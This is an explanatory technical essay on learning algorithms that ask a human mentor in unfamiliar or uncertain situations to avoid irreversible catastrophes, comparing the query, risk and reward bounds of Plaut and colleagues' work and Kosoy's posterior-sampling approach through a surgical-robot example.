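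Suppose d = 10 and the surgeon's margin always exceeds 0.2, so T_ε is zero. Over a million steps, the formulas give a regret of about 690 and 34,500 queries. Over a hundred million steps, they give about 920 and 46,000, so a hundred times as many decisions require only a third more queries. To make as few errors by asking at random, the robot would need about 175,000 queries in the shorter run and 18 million in the longer one, even with a surgeon who never wavers. These comparisons leave out constants, but the constants don't affect the difference in how the totals grow.

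The savings shrink when the surgeon often finds the options nearly equal. T_ε appears in the query bound because the agent can keep asking about near ties indefinitely, although a wrong choice there loses at most ε. If situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and the share with a margin below ε is at most proportional to ε^ρ, a variant of SAGE has regret of order T^(1/(ρ+2)) and makes about T^(2/(ρ+2)) queries, ignoring factors that depend on the model class. For ρ = 1 and a million steps, these rates give a regret of 100 and 10,000 queries. For ρ = 0, which places no restriction on the margins, the regret is 1,000 and the query bound is a million, or one query per step.

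Some classes of models require many queries to keep regret low, even when the surgeon is never torn. The paper describes a class of only √T models for which any algorithm that makes fewer than √T queries has a regret of at least √T in some case. For a million steps, √T is 1,000. As with the hidden section in the proof about intervals, the agent has to check situations one by one.

The expert may also give less feedback, saying only whether the agent's chosen action was right. When there are more than two actions, each such answer rules out less. The query bound then grows with the square of the eluder dimension and the cube of R, instead of linearly with each.

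SAGE asks about near ties, such as tissue that the surgeon might equally well cut or leave, but these aren't necessarily the dangerous decisions. It skips any decision on which the plausible models agree, whatever is at stake. That is reasonable if the true model is in the class, but if it isn't, the models can all agree on the wrong action and the agent won't ask.

In surgery, each cut also affects what the robot sees next. The paper extends the method to this case, with episodes of H steps. An agent that can ask has a large advantage over one that learns only from recordings of a noisy expert, because the number of recordings needed may be exponential in H. If the surgeon takes her favoured action 60% of the time, a recording follows her preferred course for 50 decisions in a row about once in 100 billion attempts. A robot that acts for itself can follow that course as far as it has learned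 it, then ask about the next decision. The paper's bounds count only the near ties that the surgeon would meet if she always took her favoured action, so any that the robot meets by straying from her course don't add to T_ε.

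## Asking only in unfamiliar situations: how a limited budget makes catastrophe unlikely

Random queries make a robot's mistakes rare, but any remaining mistake could be fatal. With 10,000 queries in a million steps, the robot with nine sensors still made about 9,000 mistakes. To make catastrophe unlikely, the agent also has to limit how much harm each mistake can do. In both the 2025 and the 2026 paper by Plaut and colleagues, the agent does this by using part of its query budget to ask about situations unlike any it has already asked the mentor about.

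### What a nearby answer is worth

The method depends on local generalization, the assumption that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. To state it exactly, treat each situation as a point in a space of n dimensions, for example one dimension per sensor. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that action *a* avoids catastrophe in situation *s*, and let m(s) be the action the mentor would take there. The assumption is that for some constant L and any two situations *s* and *s′*,

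|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

Both terms on the left describe safety in situation *s*, one when the robot does what the surgeon would do in *s* and the other when it does what she would do in *s′*. With L = 1, using her answer from a situation 0.01 away changes the risk by at most one percentage point. The inequality doesn't limit the risk of an action she wouldn't choose in any nearby situation.

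If the mentor always picks the safest action, local generalization follows from a more familiar assumption, Lipschitz continuity, under which the risk of any fixed action changes by at most L times the distance between two situations. Suppose the surgeon's choice for *s′* is used in *s*. Its risk there is at most L times the distance higher than in *s′*. In *s′*, it is at least as safe as the action she would choose for *s*, and that action's risk in *s′* is at most L times the distance higher than in *s*. Adding the two bounds gives the inequality with 2L in place of L.

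In the X-ray example from earlier, where the danger jumps above 3 mm, the assumption can fail if size is the only input. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better encoding would place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. Their agent only needs the distance from the current situation to the nearest relevant past query, not access to the encoding or the value of L. However, a designer who doesn't know L can't work out how much safety the guarantee provides.

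### The algorithm

The 2026 algorithm combines a default learner with a memory of the mentor's answers. The default learner can be any algorithm that learns from random queries, as in the previous section. On each step:

1. The robot observes the situation.
2. The default learner proposes an action. It also tosses a coin that comes up "ask" with probability k/T.
3. The robot searches its memory for the most similar situation in which the surgeon chose the proposed action.
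4. If that situation is more than ε away, or if there is none, the robot asks the surgeon and does what she says. It then adds the situation and her answer to its memory.
5. Otherwise, the robot takes the proposed action. If the coin came up "ask", it queries the surgeon as well, but only to train the learner.

Suppose the robot measures stiffness and blood flow, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.01. The learner proposes cutting a piece of tissue that measures (0.400, 0.200). If the surgeon has previously said to cut tissue that measured (0.404, 0.203), which is 0.005 away, the robot cuts. If the nearest tissue she said to cut is 0.03 away, it asks.

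The robot ignores stored answers that disagree with the proposal, even closer ones. If she said to leave tissue only 0.002 away, the robot still cuts. She chose to cut tissue 0.005 away, so by local generalization with L = 1, cutting here adds at most 0.5 percentage points of risk, whatever she would do with this piece. A wrong choice near the boundary between "cut" and "leave" therefore does little harm.

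The rule also means that the robot takes an action on its own only if the surgeon has chosen that action in a situation within ε of the current one.

The algorithm uses the answers to the two types of query for different purposes. The learner sees the answer to a query about an unfamiliar situation only if the coin also came up "ask" on that step. If it saw every such answer, its sample would contain too many unfamiliar situations, and the bound on its mistakes requires the same probability of asking in every situation. The memory stores only the answers from unfamiliar situations, but the proof would still hold if it stored the random answers too, because they also come from the mentor.

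In step 5, when the robot asks at random in a familiar situation, it oddly sees the surgeon's answer before acting but takes the learner's action even if she disagrees. The proof doesn't require the robot to follow her answer, though a designer could let it do so without weakening the bounds.

### Few mistakes, and each one small

The learner's proposal counts as a mistake whenever it differs from the surgeon's action. The safety proof multiplies a limit on the number of mistakes by a limit on the harm from each.

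The first limit comes from the random queries. The 2026 bound from the previous section gives an expected number of mistakes of order (T/k)(d log k + 1/σ) for smooth inputs, where d is the VC dimension, or (T/k)d for unrestricted inputs, where d is the Littlestone dimension.

This bound describes a learner acting alone, but here the robot sometimes asks for help instead of following the learner. The environment reacts to what the robot actually does, so the learner could face situations it would never have met by itself. Plaut and colleagues point out that the learner's proposals and coin tosses, the situations so far, and the surgeon's policy together determine everything the robot has done. An adversary facing the learner alone could therefore reconstruct the robot's behaviour and present the same situations. The mistake bound holds against every adversary, including this one.

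The limit on harm comes from the memory:

1. If the robot asks because a situation is unfamiliar, it does what the surgeon says and adds no risk.
2. If it doesn't ask for that reason, the surgeon chose the proposed action in some situation at most ε away.
3. By local generalization, the action is then at most Lε riskier than her own choice.

The robot makes at most R mistakes on average, so the added risks sum to at most LεR. Its chance of surviving the whole run is therefore at most LεR lower than the surgeon's. For regret measured in logarithms, the bound is LεR/μ₀, where μ₀ is the lowest chance of safety for any action in any situation.

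Neither part would be enough alone. If the robot only asked at random, it would make about T/k mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is at least one for any budget up to T, and one mistake can be fatal. If the robot only consulted its memory, each step would add a risk of at most Lε, but we couldn't rule out a mistake on every step. As we will see, q queries allow a threshold of about q^(−1/n), so the risks could add up to T/q^(1/n), which is also at least one. With both parts, the total risk is a small number of mistakes times a small risk from each, which can go to zero.

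Because the robot never observes its payoffs, its behaviour doesn't depend on which harm we care about. The same run therefore satisfies the bound for every definition of catastrophe that obeys local generalization with constant L. If we judge the robot afterwards on the risk of fatal bleeding and then on the risk of nerve damage, the bound holds for both without retraining.

### How many unfamiliar situations there can be

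The remaining step is to limit how many queries the threshold triggers, and the obvious argument is geometric. If the robot asks only when it is more than ε from every earlier query, then all queried situations are more than ε apart. A bounded space can hold only a limited number of points spaced this way, and such a set of points is called a packing. In a unit square, a packing with ε = 0.01 can contain up to roughly 12,000 points. In n dimensions, the maximum grows as 1/ε^n.

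In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues point out that this argument is wrong, because the robot checks only stored answers that match the proposal. Suppose the learner proposes cutting an unfamiliar piece of tissue. The robot asks, the surgeon says to leave it, and the robot stores "leave". If the learner then proposes cutting a nearly identical piece, the robot still finds no similar tissue that the surgeon said to cut, so it has to ask again. This can happen many times with nearly identical tissue.

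Each of these repeated queries is also a mistake by the learner, and R already limits the number of mistakes. So the proof counts the threshold's queries in two groups:

- If the learner's proposal was wrong, the query counts towards R.
- If the proposal was right, compare the query with earlier ones where the learner correctly proposed the same action. Any of those within ε would have made the new situation familiar, and the robot wouldn't have asked. So these queries do form a packing, one for each action.

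Adding the k random queries gives an expected total of order

k + R + (number of actions) × D^n/ε^n

where D is the largest distance between any two situations in the run. The input space doesn't need a fixed boundary, but if the range of observed situations doubles in every direction, the last term grows by a factor of 2^n.

The bounds on R apply when there are two possible actions. For more than two, the 2025 paper uses a standard reduction that runs one copy of the algorithm for each action. Each copy predicts whether the surgeon would choose its action. The robot asks the surgeon whenever any copy calls for a query or no copy predicts a yes. With ten possible actions, the risk bound and the query bound each grow by a factor of at most ten.

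### The two published bounds

Choosing k and ε turns these formulas into guarantees. Ignoring the factors that depend on the policy class, the smoothness of the inputs and the range of situations, the results are:

- In 2025, regret of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T, with about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) queries.
- In 2026, regret of order T^(−1/(2n+2)) × log T, with about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) queries.

Total regret therefore goes to zero, while the number of queries grows more slowly than T. The older bound on regret is slightly lower but requires more queries.

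The difference arises because the 2025 proof uses the weaker mistake bound from the previous section, with a factor of 1/p² instead of 1/p, and because the papers use different thresholds. Suppose there are two dimensions and a million steps, with constants and logarithms dropped. Under the 2025 settings, the robot asks at random on 25% of steps and makes about 16 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 0.004, for a total of about 0.06. Under the 2026 settings, it asks at random on 10% of steps and makes about 10 mistakes, each adding at most 0.01, for a total of about 0.1.

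The 2026 threshold is larger than it needs to be. In this example it triggers about 10,000 queries per action, while the learner uses 100,000. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.003 would raise the number of queries the threshold triggers to about 100,000 and lower the added risk to 0.03. The total number of queries would stay within the same order of magnitude. In general, setting ε = k^(−1/n) improves the 2026 regret from T^(−1/(2n+2)) to T^(−1/(2n)) without changing the exponent for queries. The last column of the table shows the effect.

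| Dimensions | 2025 queries | 2025 regret | 2026 queries | 2026 regret | 2026 regret with a smaller threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | T^(5/6) | T^(−1/3) | T^(3/4) | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/2) |
| 2 | T^(9/10) | T^(−1/5) | T^(5/6) | T^(−1/6) | T^(−1/4) |
| 10 | T^(41/42) | T^(−1/21) | T^(21/22) | T^(−1/22) | T^(−1/20) |

With ten dimensions, the number of queries is barely sublinear and regret barely falls. Plaut and colleagues attribute this to the number of queries needed to cover an n-dimensional space. They suggest starting with recorded data, which could fill much of the memory before the robot asks its first question.

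Both bounds limit the expected number of queries. A hospital might instead want to promise the surgeon a maximum. An appendix to the 2025 paper shows that if the expected total is at most g, the agent can permanently stop asking after √(gT) queries. The chance that it reaches this cap is at most √(g/T), so regret, measured as a difference in survival probabilities, rises by no more than that. If g is sublinear in T, the cap is too, and the extra regret goes to zero, but slowly. With an expected 100,000 queries in a million steps, the cap is about 316,000, and the upper bound on the chance of reaching it is about 32%.

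### Trading queries against risk

Neither paper gives a formula for the risk at an arbitrary budget, but it follows from the bounds above. Spend about q queries on the learner and about q on unfamiliar situations. The learner then makes about T/q mistakes, and the threshold can be as small as q^(−1/n). With L = 1 and constants and logarithms dropped, the total added risk is about

(T/q) × q^(−1/n) = T/q^((n+1)/n)

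The guarantee is useful only when this is below one, which requires more than T^(n/(n+1)) queries. For a million steps, that is 1,000 queries in one dimension and 10,000 in two. With the weaker mistake bound from 2025, the two-dimensional case requires about 63,000.

Above that minimum, more queries reduce the risk quickly. Here are the figures for two dimensions and a million steps:

| Queries | Mistakes | Largest added risk per mistake | Total added risk |
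| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 30,000 | 33 | 0.006 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 300,000 | 3 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

Doubling the budget divides the risk by 2.8, because the robot makes fewer mistakes and makes them closer to a known answer. In one dimension it would divide the risk by 4, and in a very high dimension by barely more than 2.

The factors left out of these figures can determine whether there is any guarantee. If the surgeon cuts whenever a weighted sum of the two readings is below a cut-off, her policy class has VC dimension 3. With 100,000 queries and uniform inputs, the factor d ln k + 1/σ is about 36, which raises the total from 0.03 to 1.1. With 300,000 queries, the total is about 0.24. The total is proportional to L, so if L is 0.01, these two totals fall to 0.011 and 0.0024. The curve also shows only what this algorithm can guarantee, and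 a better one might need fewer queries.

The one-dimensional algorithm in an appendix to the 2025 paper comes with explicit constants. It uses no default learner:

1. Divide the range of stiffness into buckets of length 1/g. The first time tissue falls into a bucket, ask the surgeon, and reuse her answer for everything else in that bucket.
2. After T/g steps in the same bucket, split it in half. If a half contains no earlier query, ask again the next time it comes up.

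Wrong actions occur only in buckets where the surgeon switches between cutting and leaving. Such a bucket adds at most L/g per step for at most T/g steps, or LT/g² in total. Each time a bucket is split in half, the maximum added per step also halves. The successively smaller buckets containing one switch therefore add at most LT/g² × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2LT/g². If the surgeon's policy has K segments, each with a single action, the total is at most 2LKT/g², and the robot makes at most (D + 4)g queries.

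For a surgeon with one stiffness threshold, K = 2. With L = 1, a range of length 1 and g = 20,000, the robot makes at most 100,000 queries in a million steps, and its total added risk is at most 1%. This risk bound has the same T/q² form as the curve for n = 1, but its constants make it 100 times as large as T/q² alone.

### Why a longer run can be safer

Risk only accumulates during a run, but the total can be smaller for a longer horizon because the designer chooses ε and k to suit T. With the 2026 settings and two dimensions, and again without constants and logarithms:

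| Horizon | Share of steps with a random query | Threshold | Mistakes | Total added risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 10% | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 trillion | 1% | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 |

The robot makes ten times as many mistakes in the longer run, but each adds only a hundredth as much risk. From the first step, it acts on its own only when it is within 0.0001 of a suitable answer, so it asks about tissue that the other robot would already treat as familiar. It can ask this often because, although a finer covering of the space takes more queries, they make up a smaller fraction of a trillion steps.

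### If the robot has the wrong policy class

The mistake bound assumes that some candidate policy always agrees with the surgeon. If the best candidate disagrees with her on 1% of steps, a learner as accurate as that candidate makes 10,000 mistakes in a million steps. With two dimensions and 100,000 queries, each mistake can add a risk of about 0.003, for a total of about 32, so the guarantee no longer holds. A longer horizon doesn't restore it, because mistakes now grow in proportion to T. The query bound fails too, because every mistake in an unfamiliar situation is a query, and such mistakes can keep recurring in the same place.

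A nearly perfect candidate doesn't fully solve this. When a learner can't assume that a candidate is perfect, the general bound is about T/√k extra mistakes. Multiplying that by the threshold gives T/q^(1/2 + 1/n) in n dimensions. In one dimension, this falls below one after T^(2/3) queries. In two dimensions it is T/q, which never falls below one because that would take more than T queries.

A larger class is less likely to leave out the surgeon's policy, but the earlier impossibility theorem applies if the class has no finite dimension. Large classes are also slow to search. The 2025 algorithm represents the class by a finite list of policies and updates each policy's weight after every random query. For the surgeon who uses a weighted sum of two readings, the paper's upper bound on the length of this list is about 2 × 10¹⁹ at a horizon of a million steps. In the 2026 paper, Plaut and colleagues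 write that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because producing such a list takes a lot of computation.

In one dimension, the bucket algorithm doesn't need a policy class or a known number of switches in the surgeon's policy.

### If situations cluster

Smoothness is a demanding condition for a robot because each new input must be spread out even given everything that happened before. Successive images from a surgical camera are almost identical, so given the last image, the next one lies in a tiny region of the space of images. If that region always has probability 1/1,000 under the baseline distribution, 1/σ is at least 1,000. For the surgeon with two readings and a budget of 100,000, the total then rises from 1.1 to about 33.

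The threshold still works when inputs aren't smooth, because neither the limit on the harm from each mistake nor the packing argument uses smoothness. The learner does need smooth inputs, unless the class it learns from has finite Littlestone dimension. Thresholds and weighted sums don't belong to such a class unless the inputs come from a finite set.

### If the distance measure is wrong

The algorithm needs an accurate nearest-neighbour distance in an encoding that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem.

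Small errors in the distance measure have limited effects. If measured distances are as little as a third of the true distances, the robot accepts answers from up to 3ε away, and the risk bound triples. If they are three times the true distances, the robot is safer, but in two dimensions the packing term grows ninefold.

An occasional large error in the measure is far worse, because the harm from a single mistake no longer has a useful limit. In the example with 100,000 queries, the bound allows about ten mistakes on average, even without the omitted factors. If one of them happens in a situation that the measure wrongly rates as familiar, the robot may take an action that the surgeon has never chosen in a similar situation. A low average error rate is little protection, because the measure may be wrong in the same situations as the learner.

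### If the mentor's answers change

In both papers, the mentor has a fixed policy that depends only on the situation. The risks may change over time, but because the policy doesn't, local generalization limits how much they can change.

The method depends on this assumption permanently because its memory never deletes anything. Suppose the surgeon misspeaks once and says "cut" about tissue she should have left alone. From then on, the robot treats cutting as approved within ε of that point. If inputs are uniform in two dimensions and ε is 0.003, about 30 in a million situations fall in that region. The robot cuts only when the learner also proposes it, which gives some protection, but the Lε limit on harm no longer applies.

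A surgeon who adopts a new technique has the same effect on a larger scale, since any of her old answers may now approve an action she would no longer take. Her answers can also seem to change when she sees something the sensors don't detect. She may then give different answers for two pieces of tissue with the same readings, and no policy based only on the readings can match both.

### If nobody knows the horizon

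The settings for k and ε depend on the horizon T, so the agent needs to know T in advance. Plaut and colleagues write that standard doubling tricks remove this requirement. The agent guesses a horizon, say a million steps, and uses the settings for it. If the run goes on longer, the agent restarts with a guess of two million, then four million, and so on.

This works for average regret and for the number of queries, which stays sublinear, but it can't make the total risk go to zero. An agent that doesn't know T behaves the same way during its first million steps whether it will run for one million or one trillion, so any risk it adds in those steps remains in the total for every longer horizon.

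Doubling can keep the total risk below a constant. With the 2026 exponents and two dimensions, each phase adds about 0.89 times as much risk as the one before, if we ignore logarithms. The total over all phases is then about nine times the first phase's risk, however long the agent runs. A designer who wants a lower total has to start with a longer guess, and so with a smaller threshold.

### Doing without the distance measure, or the mentor

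The 2026 paper by Plaut and colleagues made the default learner replaceable and reduced the number of queries, but kept the distance measure. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) starts with a universal prior, which gives some probability to every environment a computer program could describe, and hands control to a mentor when its uncertainty makes pursuing reward risky. It therefore needs neither a measure of distance between situations nor a list of candidate policies for the mentor.

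The paper proves sublinear regret relative to the best mentor. It also proves that the agent's own reward-seeking policy will not trigger any given event with a short description until a mentor has done so. This guarantee does not mean the total risk is small, because it no longer covers an event once a mentor has caused it. A universal prior cannot be computed exactly, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work.

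*Learning When Not to Learn* removes the mentor instead. The agent starts with a baseline policy that works well on familiar inputs, and it can abstain when an input is too far from them. Its regret is sublinear if inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, a stronger condition than smoothness. The regret bound gets worse the more often the agent meets inputs far from the familiar ones. The bound again depends exponentially on n, so it is most meaningful in low dimensions.

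## Earning reward where mistakes cannot be undone

A surgical robot could avoid ever cutting an artery by never moving, but then it would not treat anyone. The bounds so far limit only the chance of catastrophe, so they don't guarantee that the robot is useful. In their 2026 paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that the algorithm that asks in unfamiliar situations also earns nearly as much reward as its mentor, without extra queries.

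### Comparing two paths

A Markov decision process (MDP) models how one situation leads to the next. It has states, actions, a reward between 0 and 1 for each action in each state, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Plaut and colleagues study multichain MDPs, in which the agent may be unable to get from some states to others, and nobody returns it to the start.

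Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the robot's when each acts separately for T steps from the same starting point. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, if the mentor goes to Heaven and the robot goes to Hell, regret is T − 1, or 999,999 over a million steps. If regret were measured only along the robot's path, it would not increase after the first step, because every action in Hell gives the same reward.

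Separate runs are harder to analyse. After a single different action, the robot and the mentor may never be in the same state again, so we can't compare them decision by decision.

### Worse states and worse actions

The proof gets around this by adding and subtracting a third quantity: what the mentor would earn by making one decision in each state on the robot's path. Regret then splits into two parts:

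- State-based regret is the mentor's reward on its own path minus what it would earn, decision by decision, in the robot's states.
- Action-based regret is what the mentor would earn in the robot's states minus what the robot earns there.

In "Heaven or Hell", the whole loss of T − 1 is state-based.

Action-based regret is easy to limit. At each step, it is zero if the robot does what the mentor would do and at most 1 otherwise, so the total can't exceed the number of mistakes. If R limits the expected number of mistakes, as in the previous section, it also limits this part of the expected regret.

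State-based regret requires a version of local generalization for transitions. If the robot copies the mentor's action from a state at distance δ, the probability that the next state falls in any given set may change by at most L × δ. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The two runs start with the same probabilities for every state. Call the largest difference that later develops, over all sets of states, the gap.
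2. When the robot does what the mentor would do in its current state, the gap doesn't grow.
3. When the robot makes a mistake, it takes an action that the mentor chose at most ε away. The gap grows by at most Lε times the probability of a mistake on that step.
4. Summed over the run, the gap never exceeds LεR.
5. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a gap of LεR reduces expected reward by at most LεR per step, or T × LεR over the run.

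Adding the two parts gives

regret ≤ R + T × LεR

The previous section's limit on total added risk was also LεR. So algorithm settings that guarantee at most 1% added risk also guarantee that the robot loses at most 1% of the maximum reward, plus one unit per mistake. The factor of T allows for the worst case, in which the robot loses all later reward after a single wrong turn.

With two dimensions, a million steps and the 2026 settings, the robot made about 10 mistakes and added a total risk of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. It could therefore lose about 100,000 units of reward. With the smaller threshold of 0.003, this possible loss falls to about 30,000.

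### Why an idle robot doesn't qualify

The theorem applies to any agent whose total added risk stays below some bound for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. If the rewards also satisfy local generalization, the agent's regret in the MDP is at most (T + 1) times that bound.

The 1 in the factor covers action-based regret, which we can bound in the same way by replacing the probability of safety with the reward. The T covers state-based regret. At each step, we can choose any set of states and define a catastrophe as the next state falling outside that set. The bound holds for every such choice, so the robot must reach each set nearly as often as the mentor would.

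This is why the idle robot doesn't qualify. It avoids catastrophe if catastrophe means severing an artery. But if catastrophe means failing to reach the next stage of the operation, the robot's added risk is large, because a surgeon would reach that stage and the robot would not. Plaut and colleagues point out that avoiding catastrophe in one MDP generally does not ensure high reward in that MDP. To ensure high reward, the agent needs a guarantee that holds for every definition of catastrophe.

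### The final bounds

For situations with n dimensions, the 2026 settings give

regret of order L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ)

queries of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + D^n)

Here d and 1/σ mean the same as in the mistake bound, and Dⁿ is the average of the range of visited states raised to the power n. Both totals are sublinear, and Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such result for multichain MDPs with infinitely many states.

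The table leaves out everything except the powers of T. The last column uses the smaller threshold from the previous section.

| Dimensions | Regret and queries | Value at 1 million steps | Longer horizon needed to cut average regret tenfold | Regret at 1 million steps with a smaller threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 32,000 | 10,000 times | 1,000 |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 100,000 | 1 million times | 32,000 |
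| 10 | T^(21/22) | 534,000 | 10²² times | 501,000 |

The missing factors affect the reward guarantee as well as the safety guarantee. For the surgeon who decides by a weighted sum of two readings, the earlier estimate of added risk was 0.24 with 300,000 queries, so the robot might lose 24% of the maximum reward. With 100,000 queries the estimate was 1.1, which guarantees nothing because it is more than the maximum reward.

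Ortner and Ryabko (2012) studied MDPs with infinitely many states in which every error is recoverable, and Plaut and colleagues note that the regret bound in that work has the same exponent as their own. So the slow rate seems to come from the number of dimensions rather than from the traps. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because Ortner and Ryabko's agent has no mentor and learns from rewards.

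### What the transition assumption rules out

Local generalization is a stronger assumption here than it was for avoiding catastrophe alone, because the mentor's actions in two similar situations must now lead to nearly the same places as well as be about equally safe.

Suppose the robot must steer an instrument around a blood vessel. The surgeon passes on the left from one position and on the right from another position very close by. Both routes are equally good, but they lead to different states, so the assumption fails unless L is very large. The proof can't use the fact that both routes are good, because it bounds how much the two paths differ, not whether one is worse.

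The assumption also relies on some randomness in the transitions. If one action always moves the instrument to exactly 0.400 and another always moves it to exactly 0.401, the two outcomes have no probability in common, so they are as different as possible by this measure.

Small traps are a problem when the result relies on smooth inputs, because smoothness must hold in every state, including those inside a trap. If a trap covers only 1/1,000 of the baseline probability, 1/σ is at least 1,000, as with the surgical camera's images. In the example with 300,000 queries, this raises the estimate of added risk from 0.24 to about 6. The guarantee is therefore weakest for small traps, which is a drawback in a theory of irreversible mistakes. Policy classes of finite Littlestone dimension avoid this problem.

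### Choosing among a few possible worlds

Kosoy gave a different guarantee in 2019, which needs far fewer queries but much more prior knowledge. The agent starts with a finite list of N equally likely hypotheses, each specifying a transition rule and a mentor policy. There are finitely many states, and the agent knows the reward for each.

The mentor has to meet two conditions in every state. It must never take an action that reduces the best achievable long-run reward, which rules out entering traps. It must also take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some positive number b. Each hypothesis on the list has to describe a mentor who meets both conditions in that hypothetical world.

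The algorithm is a form of posterior sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true:

1. The agent divides time into short intervals. At the start of each, it samples a hypothesis and adopts an optimal policy for it. Nothing resets between intervals.
2. On each step, it looks up the action this policy recommends.
3. It checks whether the mentor might take that action under every surviving hypothesis. If so, the agent takes it.
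4. If the mentor would never take that action under at least one surviving hypothesis, the agent delegates the step to the mentor.
5. It updates its beliefs using the new state and, if it delegated, the mentor's action. It then discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

The agent may discard the sampled hypothesis partway through an interval. For the rest of the interval, it takes any action that passes the check in step 3, and delegates if no action passes.

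Suppose a robot has two hypotheses about a new instrument. Under the first, the surgeon sometimes uses it at high power. Under the second, high power is fatal and she never does. If the robot wants to use high power, it delegates to her, because it hasn't ruled out the second hypothesis. If she uses high power, the robot rules it out. If she uses low power, that is only weak evidence for the second hypothesis, since she might have done the same under the first. After enough low-power choices, the probability of the first hypothesis falls below η and the robot stops considering it.

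### Why so few queries are enough

As long as the robot keeps the true hypothesis, it takes only actions that the real mentor might take, all of which are safe. But a run of misleading observations could lead it to discard the true hypothesis. Averaged over the N hypotheses, this happens with probability at most η(N − 1).

The threshold also limits the number of queries. Suppose the robot delegates because it isn't sure of the action it wants to take:

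- It sampled a hypothesis with probability at least η under which the mentor takes this action with probability greater than b.
- Another hypothesis, also with probability at least η, implies that the mentor never takes it.

Each time the robot watches the mentor, it therefore gains information of order at least ηb on average. Its initial uncertainty is only ln N, so it delegates at most about ln N/(ηb) times on average over its lifetime. Without the threshold, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could keep the robot asking about an action that is almost certainly safe.

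Kosoy's agent runs forever, so its horizon comes from a discount factor γ slightly below 1. A reward n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as an immediate one. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which serves as the effective horizon. For 1 − γ = 10⁻⁶, that horizon is a million steps.

A shorter interval or a different threshold changes the balance between four losses, each expressed as a share of the maximum reward. Here ℓ is the interval length, and all constants are omitted:

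- ηN, because the agent might discard the true hypothesis.
- t̄/ℓ, because the agent may end an interval in a state from which it will earn somewhat less later, and shorter intervals mean more such losses. Roughly, t̄ measures how much an error that isn't fatal can cost.
- √((1 − γ)ℓ ln N/η), because the agent sometimes follows the optimal policy for the wrong hypothesis.
- (1 − γ)ℓ ln N/η² × (1/b + number of actions), because the mentor's choices on delegated steps may be worse than optimal.

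Kosoy lets η shrink as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and ℓ grow as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), so all four losses, measured as shares of reward, shrink as (1 − γ)^(1/4). Total regret is the lost share multiplied by the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), so it grows as the horizon's 3/4 power. The number of delegations grows as the horizon's 1/4 power. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the agent makes ten times as many delegations and loses a tenth as large a share of its reward. Because η and ℓ depend on γ, the designer has to choose the horizon in advance here too.

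### What the constants do to the guarantee

In Kosoy's corollary, the share of reward lost is at most

C × (N⁶ × ln N × (1/b + number of actions) × (t̄ + 1) × (1 − γ))^(1/4)

whichever hypothesis is true. The theorem says only that some constant C exists, so the following figures with C = 1 show the scale of the bound but don't predict the loss. Take an effective horizon of a million steps, four actions, a mentor with b = 0.1, and the most favourable case for errors, t̄ = 0.

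With two hypotheses, the formula gives 2⁶ × 0.693 × 14 × 10⁻⁶, whose fourth root is about 0.16. The probability of more than K delegations is at most 0.16 + 490/K. This bound is 65% for 1,000 delegations and 21% for 10,000. The bound never falls below 16%, because it includes runs in which the agent discards the true hypothesis.

| Hypotheses | Share of reward lost | Delegation scale (490 in the formula above) | Horizon at which the regret bound falls below 1 |
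| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.16 | 490 | 620 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1,300 | 11,000 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 3,700 | 350,000 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 13,500 | 32 million |

The bound for ten hypotheses is uninformative at this horizon, because no agent can lose more than the maximum reward anyway. Even with two hypotheses, a bound of 1% requires an effective horizon of about 62 billion steps.

Part of the problem is that the corollary covers the worst hypothesis on the list. Kosoy's main theorem bounds the average loss over the list, and covering the worst case multiplies that bound by N. For ten hypotheses with the same settings, the bound on the average loss is about 0.24. This guarantee is meaningful if the list fairly summarizes what the designer believes, but the robot could still do very badly in one of the ten worlds.

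With two hypotheses, balancing the losses gives a threshold of about 4% and intervals of about 13 steps. The robot may therefore discard the true hypothesis in up to 4% of cases on average, and in those cases the theorem does not guarantee that it avoids traps. A lower threshold reduces this risk but proportionally raises the limit on delegations.

### A safe but mediocre mentor

The two theories differ in what the agent can achieve. In Plaut and colleagues' theory, the robot never observes its rewards, so it cannot find out whether another action is better than the surgeon's. The theory therefore guarantees only that the robot does nearly as well as she does. The robot would have zero regret if it always asked her, and the only reason to stop asking is to save her time.

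Kosoy's agent uses its mentor mainly to learn which actions are safe. It chooses among those actions by working out which policy earns the most reward under the hypothesis it has sampled. As observations rule out wrong hypotheses, its reward approaches the optimum, even if the mentor rarely acts optimally.

Such an agent loses reward if it asks too often. Suppose there are four instruments, all safe, but only one works, giving a reward of 1 per step while the others give 0. A mentor who picks at random meets both of Kosoy's conditions for b = 0.1, since each instrument has a 25% chance of being picked. An agent that always delegates earns 0.25 per step on average and loses 75% of the available reward, however long the horizon. An agent that asks only until it knows that all four are safe, and then learns which one works, loses a share of the reward that goes to zero as the horizon grows.

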